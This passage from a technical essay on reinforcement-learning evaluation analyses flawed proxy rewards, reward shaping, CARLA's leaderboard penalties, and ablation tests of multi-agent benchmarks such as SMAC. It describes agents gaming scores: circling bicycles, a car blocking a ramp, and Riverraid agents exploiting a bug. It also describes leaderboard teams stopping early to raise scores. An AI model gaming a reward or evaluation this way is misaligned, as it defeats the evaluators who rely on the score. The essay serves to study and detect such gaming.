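Training on mean speed made the true result about 25 times worse than not training. The exact ratio means little because a stopped car's commute time keeps growing until the episode ends. The penalty in the third row kept the policy out of situations that human drivers rarely get into, such as waiting on a ramp forever.

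Scoring commute time directly can still reward a policy for making one car wait, because the score is an average. Suppose the highway in the invented example is 3 km long. If the 21st car merges without waiting, it delays each of the other 20 by about 15 seconds, or 308 seconds in total. Holding it back for up to about five minutes therefore improves the mean commute, provided it can then join without slowing anyone. Some traffic planners would accept that wait, though some drivers would not. Reporting the longest commute alongside the mean would at least make the wait visible.

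### One reward for the whole team

Because the agents share one team reward, the reward an agent receives for trying something new includes its own contribution and any change it causes in its teammates' work. An agent that is still learning contributes little and often hinders its teammates.

In an invented version of the parcel task with two robots, the first has learned to deliver one parcel a minute, while the second still moves more or less at random. The second robot delivers a parcel every ten minutes and blocks the aisle so often that the first robot's rate drops to 0.7 parcels a minute. The team delivers 0.8 parcels a minute while the second robot explores and 1.0 while it stays parked. Two skilled robots might deliver 1.8, but to become skilled, the second robot has to go through a period in which moving lowers the reward. A learning algorithm that follows the reward will tend to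 teach it to stay parked.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent's success discourages another from acting. Its example is a two-player soccer team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots produce worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. In the paper's experiments, a centralized learner, which chooses both agents' actions together, settled on inefficient policies with only one agent active.

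If each agent instead learns separately from the team reward, it is often rewarded for something a teammate did out of sight, and it cannot tell that its own last action had nothing to do with the reward. The problem grows with the size of the team, because a smaller share of the rewards then relates to any one agent.

Their remedy leaves the team reward as it is and splits up the estimate of future reward. In reinforcement learning, an action-value function *Q* estimates the return that will follow if the agents take certain actions now. Sunehag and colleagues approximate the team's *Q* by a sum with one term per agent:

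*Q*(*h*¹, …, *h*ᵈ, *a*¹, …, *a*ᵈ) ≈ *Q*₁(*h*¹, *a*¹) + … + *Q*_d(*h*ᵈ, *a*ᵈ)

Here *d* is the number of agents, *hⁱ* is what agent *i* has observed so far and *aⁱ* is its action. The algorithm trains only the sum, against the team reward. But each term can use only one agent's observations, so a reward that one agent's observations help predict tends to end up in that agent's term. In a game called Fetch, two agents earn the team 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for bringing it back. Each agent's term rose shortly before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the algorithm received no information about which agent had earned the points. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term, which also gives the highest sum.

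This method is VDN, one of the two algorithms whose ranking on SMAC changed with the choice of maps. Sunehag and colleagues compared it with centralized and separate learners on seven small maze tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes for each combination, and the versions with decomposition did much better overall. But on a Fetch map where a single corridor connects the two ends, one agent still became inactive. A likely reason is that a clumsy agent in a single corridor holds up its teammate however the credit is divided.

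Weight sharing, in which both agents use the same neural network, solved the single-corridor map. Anything one agent learns is immediately available to the other, so neither can fall behind. Each agent also received a label identifying it, so that the two could take different roles. Weight sharing can cause trouble when the agents need to differ, as it did in a game called Checkers, where one agent's apples and lemons count ten times as much as the other's.

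Checkers also shows that individual scores can mislead anyone trying to detect lazy agents. The first agent scores 10 points for an apple and −10 for a lemon, and the second scores 1 and −1. Lemons block the way to the apples. In the best team strategy, the second agent eats the lemons in the way and leaves the apples to the first. The second agent's total can then be negative, even though the team depends on it.

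Another approach rewards each agent for the difference its action makes to the team reward. Sunehag and colleagues note that these difference rewards are easy to learn from but can be impractical, because calculating them requires knowing the full state. They also wouldn't have helped the second parcel robot. While it explores, it changes the team's output by 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 parcels a minute, so the reward is still higher for staying parked. Difference rewards reflect an agent's own effect more clearly, but this helps only if that effect is not harmful at first.

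A sum can also misrepresent tasks in which one agent's best action depends on the other's. Suppose two robots earn 1 if both lift a table and 0 if both wait. If only one lifts, the table tips and they lose 2. No sum with one term per robot can match these values, because in any such sum the two matching cases have the same total as the two mismatched ones, and here the totals are 1 and −4. If the robots choose independently during training, the best-fitting sum gives lifting a higher value than waiting only when the partner lifts more than 40% of the time. Two robots that start by mostly waiting can therefore both learn to keep waiting.

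Later methods combine the agents' terms in more complicated ways than a sum. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes QMIX, which uses a nonlinear mixing network, and QTRAN, another method in the same family. They all rest on the assumption that the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action.

None of this is visible in the team reward. A team that delivers 1.0 parcels a minute looks fine unless the evaluator knows that two working robots could deliver 1.8. Giving every agent the same reward is still common, as in the planetary exploration study by Rubio and colleagues.

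### Totals over time

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps, which help an agent learn when the final goal is far away or rarely reached. The agent trains on *R* + *F*, where *R* is the original reward and *F* is the extra reward for a step that looks like progress. The return adds up *F* over the whole episode, so an agent that can undo a step and repeat it receives *F* again each time.

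Soccer is a common illustration. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a hypothetical player that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), observed the same fault with a simulated bicycle. In their setup, the agent earned a reward whenever it moved closer to the goal, and moving further away cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. The behavior was easy to notice from the bicycle's path, and Randløv and Alstrøm traced it to the reward function.

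Klassen's slides also give a small numerical version of the bicycle example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that rocks back and forth for a little over 200 steps collects more reward than it would by going straight to the goal, and it can keep adding to that total.

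The repair is to charge for steps backward exactly what steps forward pay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state according to how promising it looks. For a step from state *s* to state *s*′, the extra reward is

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of *n* steps that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

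[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁), so these cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(*s*₂) and to every other state between the first and the last. What remains is

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end, the first term disappears. The total extra reward is then −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every policy from a given starting state, so the policy with the highest return before shaping still has the highest return afterwards. In an episode that never ends, the first term approaches zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

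Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of action values. Shaping changes the value of taking action *a* in state *s* from *Q*(*s*, *a*) to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Because Φ(*s*) is the same for every action available in that state, the order of the actions stays the same. This holds for any policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

For the soccer player, let Φ be 1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Making contact gives a reward of 0.99, and losing contact gives −1. The −1 comes one step later, so it discounts to −0.99 and the two rewards cancel. The player therefore no longer gains anything by touching the ball repeatedly. The cancellation depends only on the sequence of states, so it also works for a team whose members all receive the shaped reward.

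Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, apart from rescaling the reward. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy score best in some task. The guarantee doesn't correct a flaw in the original reward, so adding a potential to mean highway speed would still leave the parked car on the ramp. It also applies only to the best policy, and a real learner may stop at a poor one.

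Evaluators also have reason to leave shaping out of the score they report, because the shaped return differs from the original by −Φ(*s*₀). Two teams that start in different positions therefore get different scores for equally good play. If a time limit ends the episode, the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) can also remain, and a player then gets credit for happening to touch the ball when time runs out.

Potential-based shaping is still in use. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) trains a robot to kick, using a potential based on how well the robot is balanced. It also gives the robot a flat reward at every step for staying upright. Over an episode, these rewards could add up to enough to make standing still worthwhile, so the researchers cut the reward to a tenth until the robot has touched the ball. Adjusting the weight in this way doesn't provide the guarantee that a potential does.

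### Progress multiplied by penalties

Adding a safety penalty to a score requires deciding how many kilometers of driving offset one collision. Multiplying the score by a penalty avoids that decision, since each collision removes a fixed share of the agent's current score. CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software, used this kind of score for several years. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the driving score for a route is the share of the route completed times a penalty. The penalty starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a number below 1 that depends on the type of infraction.

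Assume that a car commits *r* infractions per kilometer, all of one type with multiplier *p*, on a route of *D* kilometers. If it stops after *d* kilometers, its score is

*S*(*d*) = (*d*/*D*) × *p*^(*rd*).

The first factor grows in proportion to the distance, while the second shrinks exponentially. To find the best stopping point, take the logarithm, which is ln *d* − ln *D* − *rd* ln(1/*p*), and set its slope to zero. This gives 1/*d* = *r* ln(1/*p*), or

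*d* = 1 / (*r* ln(1/*p*)).

A hypothetical car with *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6 on a 10 km route gets its highest score by stopping at 3.9 km. It scores 0.144 by stopping there and 0.078 by finishing, so stopping early nearly doubles its score. The best stopping point doesn't depend on the length of the route, so the relative advantage of stopping early grows on longer routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that the 20 validation routes in version 2.0 of the leaderboard averaged 12.39 km. At that length, the same car would score 0.116 by stopping at 3.9 km and 0.042 by finishing.

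The best stopping point comes after *rd* = 1/ln(1/*p*) infractions, which is about two when *p* is 0.6. A car expected to commit more than two over the whole route does better by stopping early, and one expected to commit fewer should finish.

This calculation assumes that infractions are evenly spaced along the road. If they occur at random at the same average rate, some trips have fewer than average, and the average score becomes (*d*/*D*) × e^(−*r*(1 − *p*)*d*). Stopping early still has an advantage, though a smaller one. The best stopping point moves to 5 km, where the average score is 0.184, compared with 0.135 for finishing.

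CARLA's organizers reported that teams had learned to end the simulation after a certain percentage of the route, and objected that this went "against the spirit of the leaderboard." The teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to drive better. Readers can spot this strategy because CARLA publishes route completion next to the driving score, and a car that stops early has low completion and few infractions.

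In March 2025, the organizers introduced version 2.1 with a new penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as 1/(1 + Σ *cn*), where *n* is the number of infractions of a given type and *c* is a coefficient for how serious that type is. Hitting a pedestrian has a coefficient of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.7 and running a red light 0.4. At a constant infraction rate, the score after *d* kilometers is

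*S*(*d*) = (*d*/*D*) / (1 + *crd*),

which rises with every kilometer. The table applies both formulas to the invented car on the 10 km route, with all its infractions counted as collisions with vehicles under the new one.

| Penalty | Score if the car stops at 3.9 km | Score if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, multiplier 0.6 | 0.144 | 0.078 |
| Version 2.1, coefficient 0.7 | 0.165 | 0.222 |

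The organizers wrote that early stopping "will no longer be valid." That is true if infractions come at a constant rate, but not in general. Suppose a car drives the first half of a route perfectly and would hit two vehicles in the second half. It scores 0.5 if it stops halfway and 1/(1 + 1.4) = 0.42 if it finishes. Exploiting this would require predicting where the car will do badly, which is harder than stopping at a fixed distance. The reward for continuing is also small by the end of the route, where the last kilometer adds only about 0.005 to the invented car's score.

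Changing the formula also meant that new scores could not be compared with earlier ones. The invented car's score for a full route rises from 0.078 to 0.222 although it drives exactly as before, and CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

CARLA evaluates one car at a time, but a multiplied penalty would affect a team the same way. If the parcel robots commit one infraction for every four parcels and each infraction multiplies the team's score by 0.6, they score highest by delivering eight of the 20 parcels and then parking. It is safer to report deliveries and infractions separately, or to set a limit on infractions in the success condition.

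Both versions of the leaderboard average the driving score over routes, which is not the same as multiplying the average completion by the average penalty. For example, a car might finish one route with a penalty of 0.2 and complete 20% of another with a penalty of 1. It would score 0.2 on each, so its overall score would be 0.2. But its average completion would be 60% and its average penalty 0.6, which multiply to 0.36. Reconstructing the score from the published averages can therefore give a misleading result.

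### Stronger optimization of a flawed score

In the highway case, a flawed score did little harm with small networks but a lot with large ones. Pan and colleagues looked for the same pattern using nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient and an Atari game. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as the policy became more capable. In four of those five, behavior changed suddenly as the true reward fell, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

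Longer training and finer control also made the search stronger, as larger networks did. In the Atari game, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same.

A simple model helps to explain this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which concerns AI systems trained on human preferences, writes the proxy as a weighted average:

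proxy = α × (true quality) + (1 − α) × (spurious feature),

with α between 0 and 1. The spurious feature is anything that raises the proxy without making the result better. An optimizer that looks for a high proxy has no reason to prefer one source of it over the other. On the highway, merging smoothly raises the mean speed a little and blocking the ramp raises it more. A weak optimizer may never discover the second option.

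The true result can improve even as the gap grows. Suppose α is 0.5, and true quality and the spurious feature are independent of each other, each normally distributed across candidate policies with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a developer picks the candidate with the highest proxy out of ten, its true quality averages 1.09, while that of the truly best candidate averages 1.54. With 1,000 candidates, these averages rise to 2.29 and 3.24. The loss from using the proxy roughly doubles, but the chosen policy is still much better than before. Stronger selection makes the true result worse only when the highest proxy scores come at the expense of true quality, as they do when a car blocks the ramp.

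A proxy's correlation with the true reward is a poor guide to what will happen when a policy is optimized for that proxy. Pan and colleagues found clear harm from several proxies that correlated positively with the true reward. The only proxy they tested that correlated negatively was mean speed on the merging highway. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found a positive correlation for mean speed in the same simulator. The two results are compatible because Pan and colleagues used episodes from policies being trained on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues used the behavior of a policy that imitates people. When people drive, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes, but the correlation fails in situations that people rarely create.

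Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a condition for safe optimization. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let χ² measure how much the new policy's behavior differs from the base policy's, based on how often each of them visits every combination of state and action. They proved that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

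where both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. The new policy must also avoid situations that the base policy never visits at all.

Suppose ρ = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.45. If χ² is 0.25, the square-root term is 0.3 and the true reward improves by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 1, the lower bound would be −0.19, and the theorem would no longer rule out that the true reward fell. An improvement in the proxy is therefore more convincing when the policy's behavior stays close to what people had already seen.

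The penalty in the highway table comes from this result, and its effect depended heavily on its strength. At a quarter of the best strength, the median true reward was −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as with no penalty. At five times the best strength, it was −1.85 thousand, still better than the base policy. Setting the penalty too high was therefore less harmful than setting it too low. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do.

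People can also optimize for a score, as they did on CARLA's leaderboard. The organizers wrote that participants found the early-stopping strategy "over time," and a participant can adjust when a car stops without retraining it. Developers likewise optimize for an evaluation score when they use it to choose between versions of their software, even if they never train on it.

Optimizing a proxy is also sometimes harmless. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a shaping term built from a potential, the two have the same best policies. A less exact proxy can also work if the behavior that scores highest happens to serve the real goal. Pan and colleagues saw this in the Atari game *Riverraid*, where the player flies a plane over a river and earns points for shooting enemies and passing checkpoints. They rewarded the policy for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and used the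 game's own points as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, and they earned a high survival reward without flying.

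## Testing the score with policies that ought to fail

Some of the *Riverraid* agents earned a high survival reward without flying. An evaluator can look for such cases deliberately by scoring a policy that lacks the ability the task is supposed to require. That policy should score badly, and if it doesn't, a high score on the task is not evidence that other policies have the ability.

### Removing one ability at a time

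The evaluator first lists the abilities the task is said to require. For the invented parcel task, these might be seeing the parcels and the other robots, remembering which shelves are empty, and sharing the work. The evaluator then builds a policy that lacks one of these abilities, usually by withholding an input, and compares its score with the full policy's. The reward, training time and tuning effort should stay the same, because a badly trained policy can fail no matter what it observes.

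| Policy | What the agents do | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Stay still | The score doesn't require any action |
| Random | Pick actions by chance | The score doesn't require a purpose |
| Open-loop | Follow a plan based on the time step and their identity | A memorized sequence is enough |
| Observation-free | Act without any input, including the time step | Fixed habits are enough |
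| Memoryless | Respond only to the current observation | The current observation contains enough information |
| Single-worker | One works and the rest stay parked | One agent can earn the score alone |

Idle, random and single-worker policies take very little effort to test. Idle and random policies need no training, and an evaluator can often write a single-worker policy by hand. Policy B, in which one robot carries all the parcels, is a single-worker policy. In Tang and colleagues' common-color task, random choice would have done as well as the separate robots.

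The random policy is also a baseline for judging the others. Suppose that in the parcel task the full policy delivers 19 parcels, a memoryless policy 15 and a random policy 3. The memoryless policy then achieves (15 − 3)/(19 − 3) = 75% of the full policy's improvement over chance, so memory accounts for at most the remaining 25%.

The evaluator can either retrain a policy without the input or hide the input from a policy that has already learned to use it. If a robot trained with a camera crashes when someone covers the lens, that robot relies on the camera. But another robot, trained without a camera, might do the same job by following the wall, so only retraining can show that the task doesn't require a camera.

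A single open-loop policy that reliably wins proves that winning doesn't require observations. A losing one doesn't prove that observations are required, because there may be a better open-loop policy that the learning algorithm didn't find.

### Open-loop policies in StarCraft

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested the StarCraft benchmark SMAC in this way. Algorithms were then winning nearly every episode on most of SMAC's maps, and researchers treated those wins as evidence of coordination under partial information.

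Their argument starts with a Dec-POMDP in which every episode begins in the same state and the same joint action in a given state always has the same result. Someone could run the best team once, record each agent's action at each time step, and replay those actions in the next episode. The replay would pass through the same states and earn the same return, but each agent would need only the time step and its own identity to select its actions.

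To find out how close SMAC comes to this case, they compared open-loop policies with policies that received the usual observations as well as the time step. They trained both kinds with QMIX and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization. Both algorithms could use the full state to estimate values during training, but the policies could not use it when they acted.

On four maps, the open-loop MAPPO policies won as often as the full ones. One was 3s5z, where three stalkers and five zealots (two types of combat unit) fight an identical team. On other maps, such as 8m_vs_9m, where eight marines fight nine, the open-loop policies did much worse but still had high win rates.

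On the map 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing useful, but open-loop QMIX performed well. An evaluator who had tried only MAPPO might have concluded that the map requires observations. Neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy on four of the benchmark's 14 maps (3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m), but such policies could still exist.

The open-loop policies also had SMAC's list of each agent's currently available actions, which Ellis and colleagues left in place. The list includes an attack on a particular enemy only when that enemy is in range. A policy that always prefers to attack enemy 3 and otherwise moves right will therefore walk until enemy 3 comes into range and then fire, although its preferences never change. The results show that the time step, the agent's identity and this list are often enough to win, but not how well a policy would do without the list.

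### Predicting values without the observations

The same study included a masking test on trained policies. A QMIX network estimates the return from the team's actions. Ellis and colleagues recorded these estimates over thousands of episodes and trained a second network to predict them from inputs in which some or all of the observations and state information were set to zero. If the second network predicts well with all of this information hidden, the time within the episode is enough to estimate the return.

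With everything hidden, the typical error was below 12% of the average value on every map tested except 5m_vs_6m. Hiding information did not cause all of that error, because the second network also made errors when nothing was hidden. Compared with that baseline, hiding everything raised the error by at most 7 percentage points on any original map.

This is weaker evidence than a successful open-loop policy, since a good estimate of the return doesn't always identify the best action. Suppose a robot at a junction can expect a return of 10.0 if it turns left and 9.8 if it turns right. A prediction of 9.9 is within about 1% of both values, but the robot can't use it to choose a direction. The masking test is more useful for finding which information matters. On the maps the same researchers redesigned, enemy health was the most important single feature.

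### Random teams and starting positions

An open-loop policy depends on episodes being alike, so Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2, a new benchmark that varies them. It draws the units at random before each episode. Each unit has a 45% chance of being each of two common types and a 10% chance of being a special type, such as a healer that can't attack. The starting positions also vary. Either the two teams face each other in a random mirrored arrangement, or the enemies surround the learning agents. Each unit type also has its true sight and attack ranges instead of fixed ranges shared by all types.

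The open-loop policy failed to learn well on any of the new maps, even those where full policies often won. Hiding everything in the masking test now added 12 to 18 percentage points to the error on the three maps with five units per side. Both results support the claim that agents must respond to what they observe. When the researchers fixed the starting positions again, MAPPO's win rate on the five-unit maps returned to nearly 100%.

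In the redesigned benchmark, memory matters less than observations. Memoryless networks still learned reasonable policies, though they did significantly worse than recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. A high win rate on SMACv2 is therefore better evidence that agents use their observations than that they remember them.

Ellis and colleagues made a further variant to test whether agents can cope when a teammate has information they lack. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Every other agent has a probability *p* of being able to see it, and otherwise the enemy stays hidden from that agent. With *p* = 1, teams came close to solving some of the tasks. With *p* = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates. This gap shows that the hidden information was useful and that the agents had not learned to make up for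 its absence. It appeared only after the researchers removed the list of available actions, which had shown agents which enemies they could attack.

Phan, Ritz and colleagues took another approach with MessySMAC, their benchmark in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023). It keeps the original maps and adds randomness, so researchers can compare results on the same map with and without the randomness. In the main experiments, each episode began with ten steps of random actions, and each measured value in an observation had a 15% chance of having its sign reversed.

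Win rates fell as Phan and colleagues increased either the number of random initial steps or the rate of wrong observations, but this alone doesn't show that the original scores came from memorized sequences. Enemies can attack during the random steps, so a team may already be damaged when its policy takes over. Wrong observations can also lower the win rate of a policy that used its observations properly. Comparing open-loop and full policies under the same settings would separate these explanations.

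### Success without observations

A team can also succeed without observations if the agents can choose behavior that is easy for their teammates to predict. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built the Prediction Game to demonstrate this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict what the other three will choose at that step. Each agent sees its two neighbors' previous actions. The team reward depends on how many predictions are correct.

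Agents can predict one another's actions in this game without modeling one another, although the game appears to require it. They also choose the actions to be predicted, so they can settle on a fixed pattern during training and then predict that pattern. The researchers tested this with recurrent and memoryless networks, each with and without observations. They then replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

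| Agents | Score with training partners | Score after two partners are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless, with observations | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, without observations | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, without observations | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents without observations scored about 9, close to the 10 that the best agents achieved, so a high score in the game doesn't require observing the other agents. In the replacement test, the scores of all four types fell to between 4 and 5, which shows that agents with observations didn't use them to adapt to the new partners.

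Tessera and colleagues tested whether this was because the networks were too weak to learn from observations. They trained new agents alongside two of the rule-following partners from the start. Each partner repeats an action for several steps before moving to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. It starts each episode at a random point in the cycle, so the learning agents have to observe where it is. Recurrent agents now learned to predict well, memoryless agents did worse, and agents without observations failed. The agents' actions also depended much more strongly on their observations than before. The same kinds of network could therefore learn to use observations, but the original game did little to reward it.

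The Prediction Game makes this shortcut unusually easy because it lets agents choose the answers to their own test. The same paper examined existing benchmarks, including MaBrax, in which separate agents control parts of one simulated robot's body to try to move it forward. In some MaBrax tasks, agents earned substantial returns without any observations, even of the time step.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

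In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. They trained recurrent and memoryless policies with MAPPO and with IPPO, a version in which each agent learns from its own value estimate. They tuned the settings for each scenario and used ten random seeds, which determine the chance events in a training run.

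The main test compares a recurrent policy with a memoryless one trained with the same seed, algorithm and scenario, which removes some of the chance variation between runs. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the differences in return favor memory more than chance would explain. By this test, memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). At the 5% significance level used, about two of the 37 tests would be positive by chance if memory helped nowhere, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 16.

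The audit also uses entropy and mutual information to measure how agents' actions depend on different kinds of information. Entropy, written *H*, is the uncertainty about something in bits. Mutual information, written *I*, is how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "when we already know." For agents *i* and *j*, *o* is the current observation, *a* is the action and *h* is the history before the current step.

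History use is the share of the uncertainty about an agent's action that its history removes, once we know its current observation:

history use = *I*(*hᵢ*; *aᵢ* | *oᵢ*) / *H*(*aᵢ* | *oᵢ*).

Private information flow is the share of the uncertainty about agent *j*'s action that agent *i*'s history and observation remove, once we know everything that *j* has observed and done:

private information flow = *I*(*hᵢ*, *oᵢ*; *aⱼ* | *hⱼ*, *oⱼ*) / *H*(*aⱼ* | *hⱼ*, *oⱼ*).

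Action coupling is the share that one agent's action reveals about the other's action at the same moment, once we know both current observations:

action coupling = *I*(*aᵢ*; *aⱼ* | *oᵢ*, *oⱼ*) / *H*(*aⱼ* | *oᵢ*, *oⱼ*).

Suppose two robots repeatedly meet at a doorway that always looks the same to them. They take turns going first, but each robot independently does the wrong thing one time in ten. Each robot is equally likely to go or wait given only the current view, so the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. Knowing whose turn it is reduces this to 0.47 bits, so history use is 53%. Action coupling is 32%, because if one robot goes, the other probably waits. Private information flow is zero, because each robot knows whose turn it is and its partner's history adds nothing.

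A fourth measure, influence over time, measures how much one agent's past helps predict a second agent's current action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. In one task from the Multi-Particle Environments (MPE), a set of simple simulations, a stationary speaker sees which place is the goal and sends messages to a listener that has to go there. Influence over time was stronger in this task than in the other two MPE tasks.

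Estimates from limited data can be above zero even when there is no real dependence. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which breaks the actions' connection to observations, history and other agents. They counted a property as present if the original estimate exceeded the average estimate from the shuffled data. The table shows how many scenarios passed each test. It includes Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and Overcooked, a cooking game whose second version hides some information from players. SMAX is a faster reimplementation of SMAC.

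| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises the score | Private information flow | Action coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, redesigned maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, first version | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
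| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

In the other 21 scenarios, the test showed no advantage from memory, but this doesn't prove that memory is useless there. A recurrent policy can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is at least as good as the best memoryless one. Yet on one MaBrax task with a four-legged robot, the recurrent policies typically earned about 1,000 points less, so their training evidently failed to find policies as good as the memoryless ones. Tessera and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear advantage in Hanabi to the algorithms' failure to use recurrent networks well. The current observation may also contain much of the relevant history, as in their 2025 experiments, where players could see the whole discard pile.

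The information measures need more caution than the scores. For each, the researchers took the highest value over all agents and combinations of algorithm and network. A positive result may therefore come from a single agent under one algorithm, while a negative result means they found the property nowhere. The threshold is also low, since random error alone can put an estimate above an average about half the time. A stricter test would require the original estimate to exceed, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

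The memoryless policies test the history measure because their actions depend only on the current observation, so their true history use is zero. But the audit's estimates for them are often well above zero. In an Overcooked kitchen shaped like a ring, estimated history use with IPPO was 17% for memoryless policies and 9% for recurrent ones. On the four-legged robot, the estimates were 46% and 2%. A likely cause is that successive observations resemble each other, so past observations seem informative when the estimate doesn't fully account for the current one. Shuffling doesn't correct this error, because it also breaks the link between actions and current observations. History use exceeded the shuffled baseline in all 37 scenarios, but this is therefore weak evidence that agents used their history.

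Private information flow has a similar problem. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent acts on its own history and current observation, perhaps with some randomness of its own. If we know both fully, a teammate's history adds no information about the action. The exact value is therefore zero for every team, and a positive estimate must come from an incomplete record of the history or from estimation error. The estimates may still be useful. They were positive in one of five scenarios in the first version of Overcooked and nine of 11 in the second, which hides information by design. This suggests that the estimates respond to differences between tasks. Tessera and colleagues regard it as validation of the measure, but it doesn't suggest that the estimates measure what the formula defines.

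These problems hardly affect the count of 16 scenarios in which memory helped, because that count depends mainly on a direct comparison of scores.

### Conflicting results on StarCraft

The audit found that memory helps on all nine original StarCraft maps it tested. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that open-loop policies, which remember nothing, can match full policies on some of the same maps. The table compares the results on five maps in both studies. The gain from memory is the median difference in return between paired recurrent and memoryless policies.

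| Map | Open-loop policy in SMAC | Gain from memory in SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | Matches the full policy | 1.24 |
| 3s5z | Matches the full policy | 1.17 |
| 5m_vs_6m | No good policy found | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy found | 0.34 |
| 6h_vs_8z | No good policy found | 0.17 |

The gain from memory was largest on the two maps where a memorized sequence was enough. This may be because agents used memory to keep track of time. An open-loop policy receives the time step and a recurrent network can count steps, but a memoryless network has no access to the time step unless its observations reveal it. If the best strategy is a fixed sequence, memory could raise the score by helping an agent keep track of its place in the sequence, even though the agent doesn't need to infer anything about hidden enemies or teammates. The pattern is only suggestive, since there are five maps and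 the gain may also be small on hard maps because every policy does badly there.

The conflict could also be due to software, since the open-loop study used the original game and the audit used SMAX. Small differences in enemy behavior or in how much the starting positions vary could determine whether a fixed sequence works. The audit didn't test open-loop policies, so we don't know whether they succeed in SMAX.

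The studies' conclusions about the redesign also seem to conflict. The audit found private information flow in six of the nine original maps and two of the three redesigned ones, or 67% of each. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased the need for teammates' information as intended. But with only three redesigned maps, a different result on one would change 67% to 33% or 100%, and the measure has the problems described above. Ellis and colleagues also added random teams and starting positions mainly to keep memorized action sequences from working. They designed the separate variant with hidden enemies to make teammates' information matter, and the audit didn't include it.

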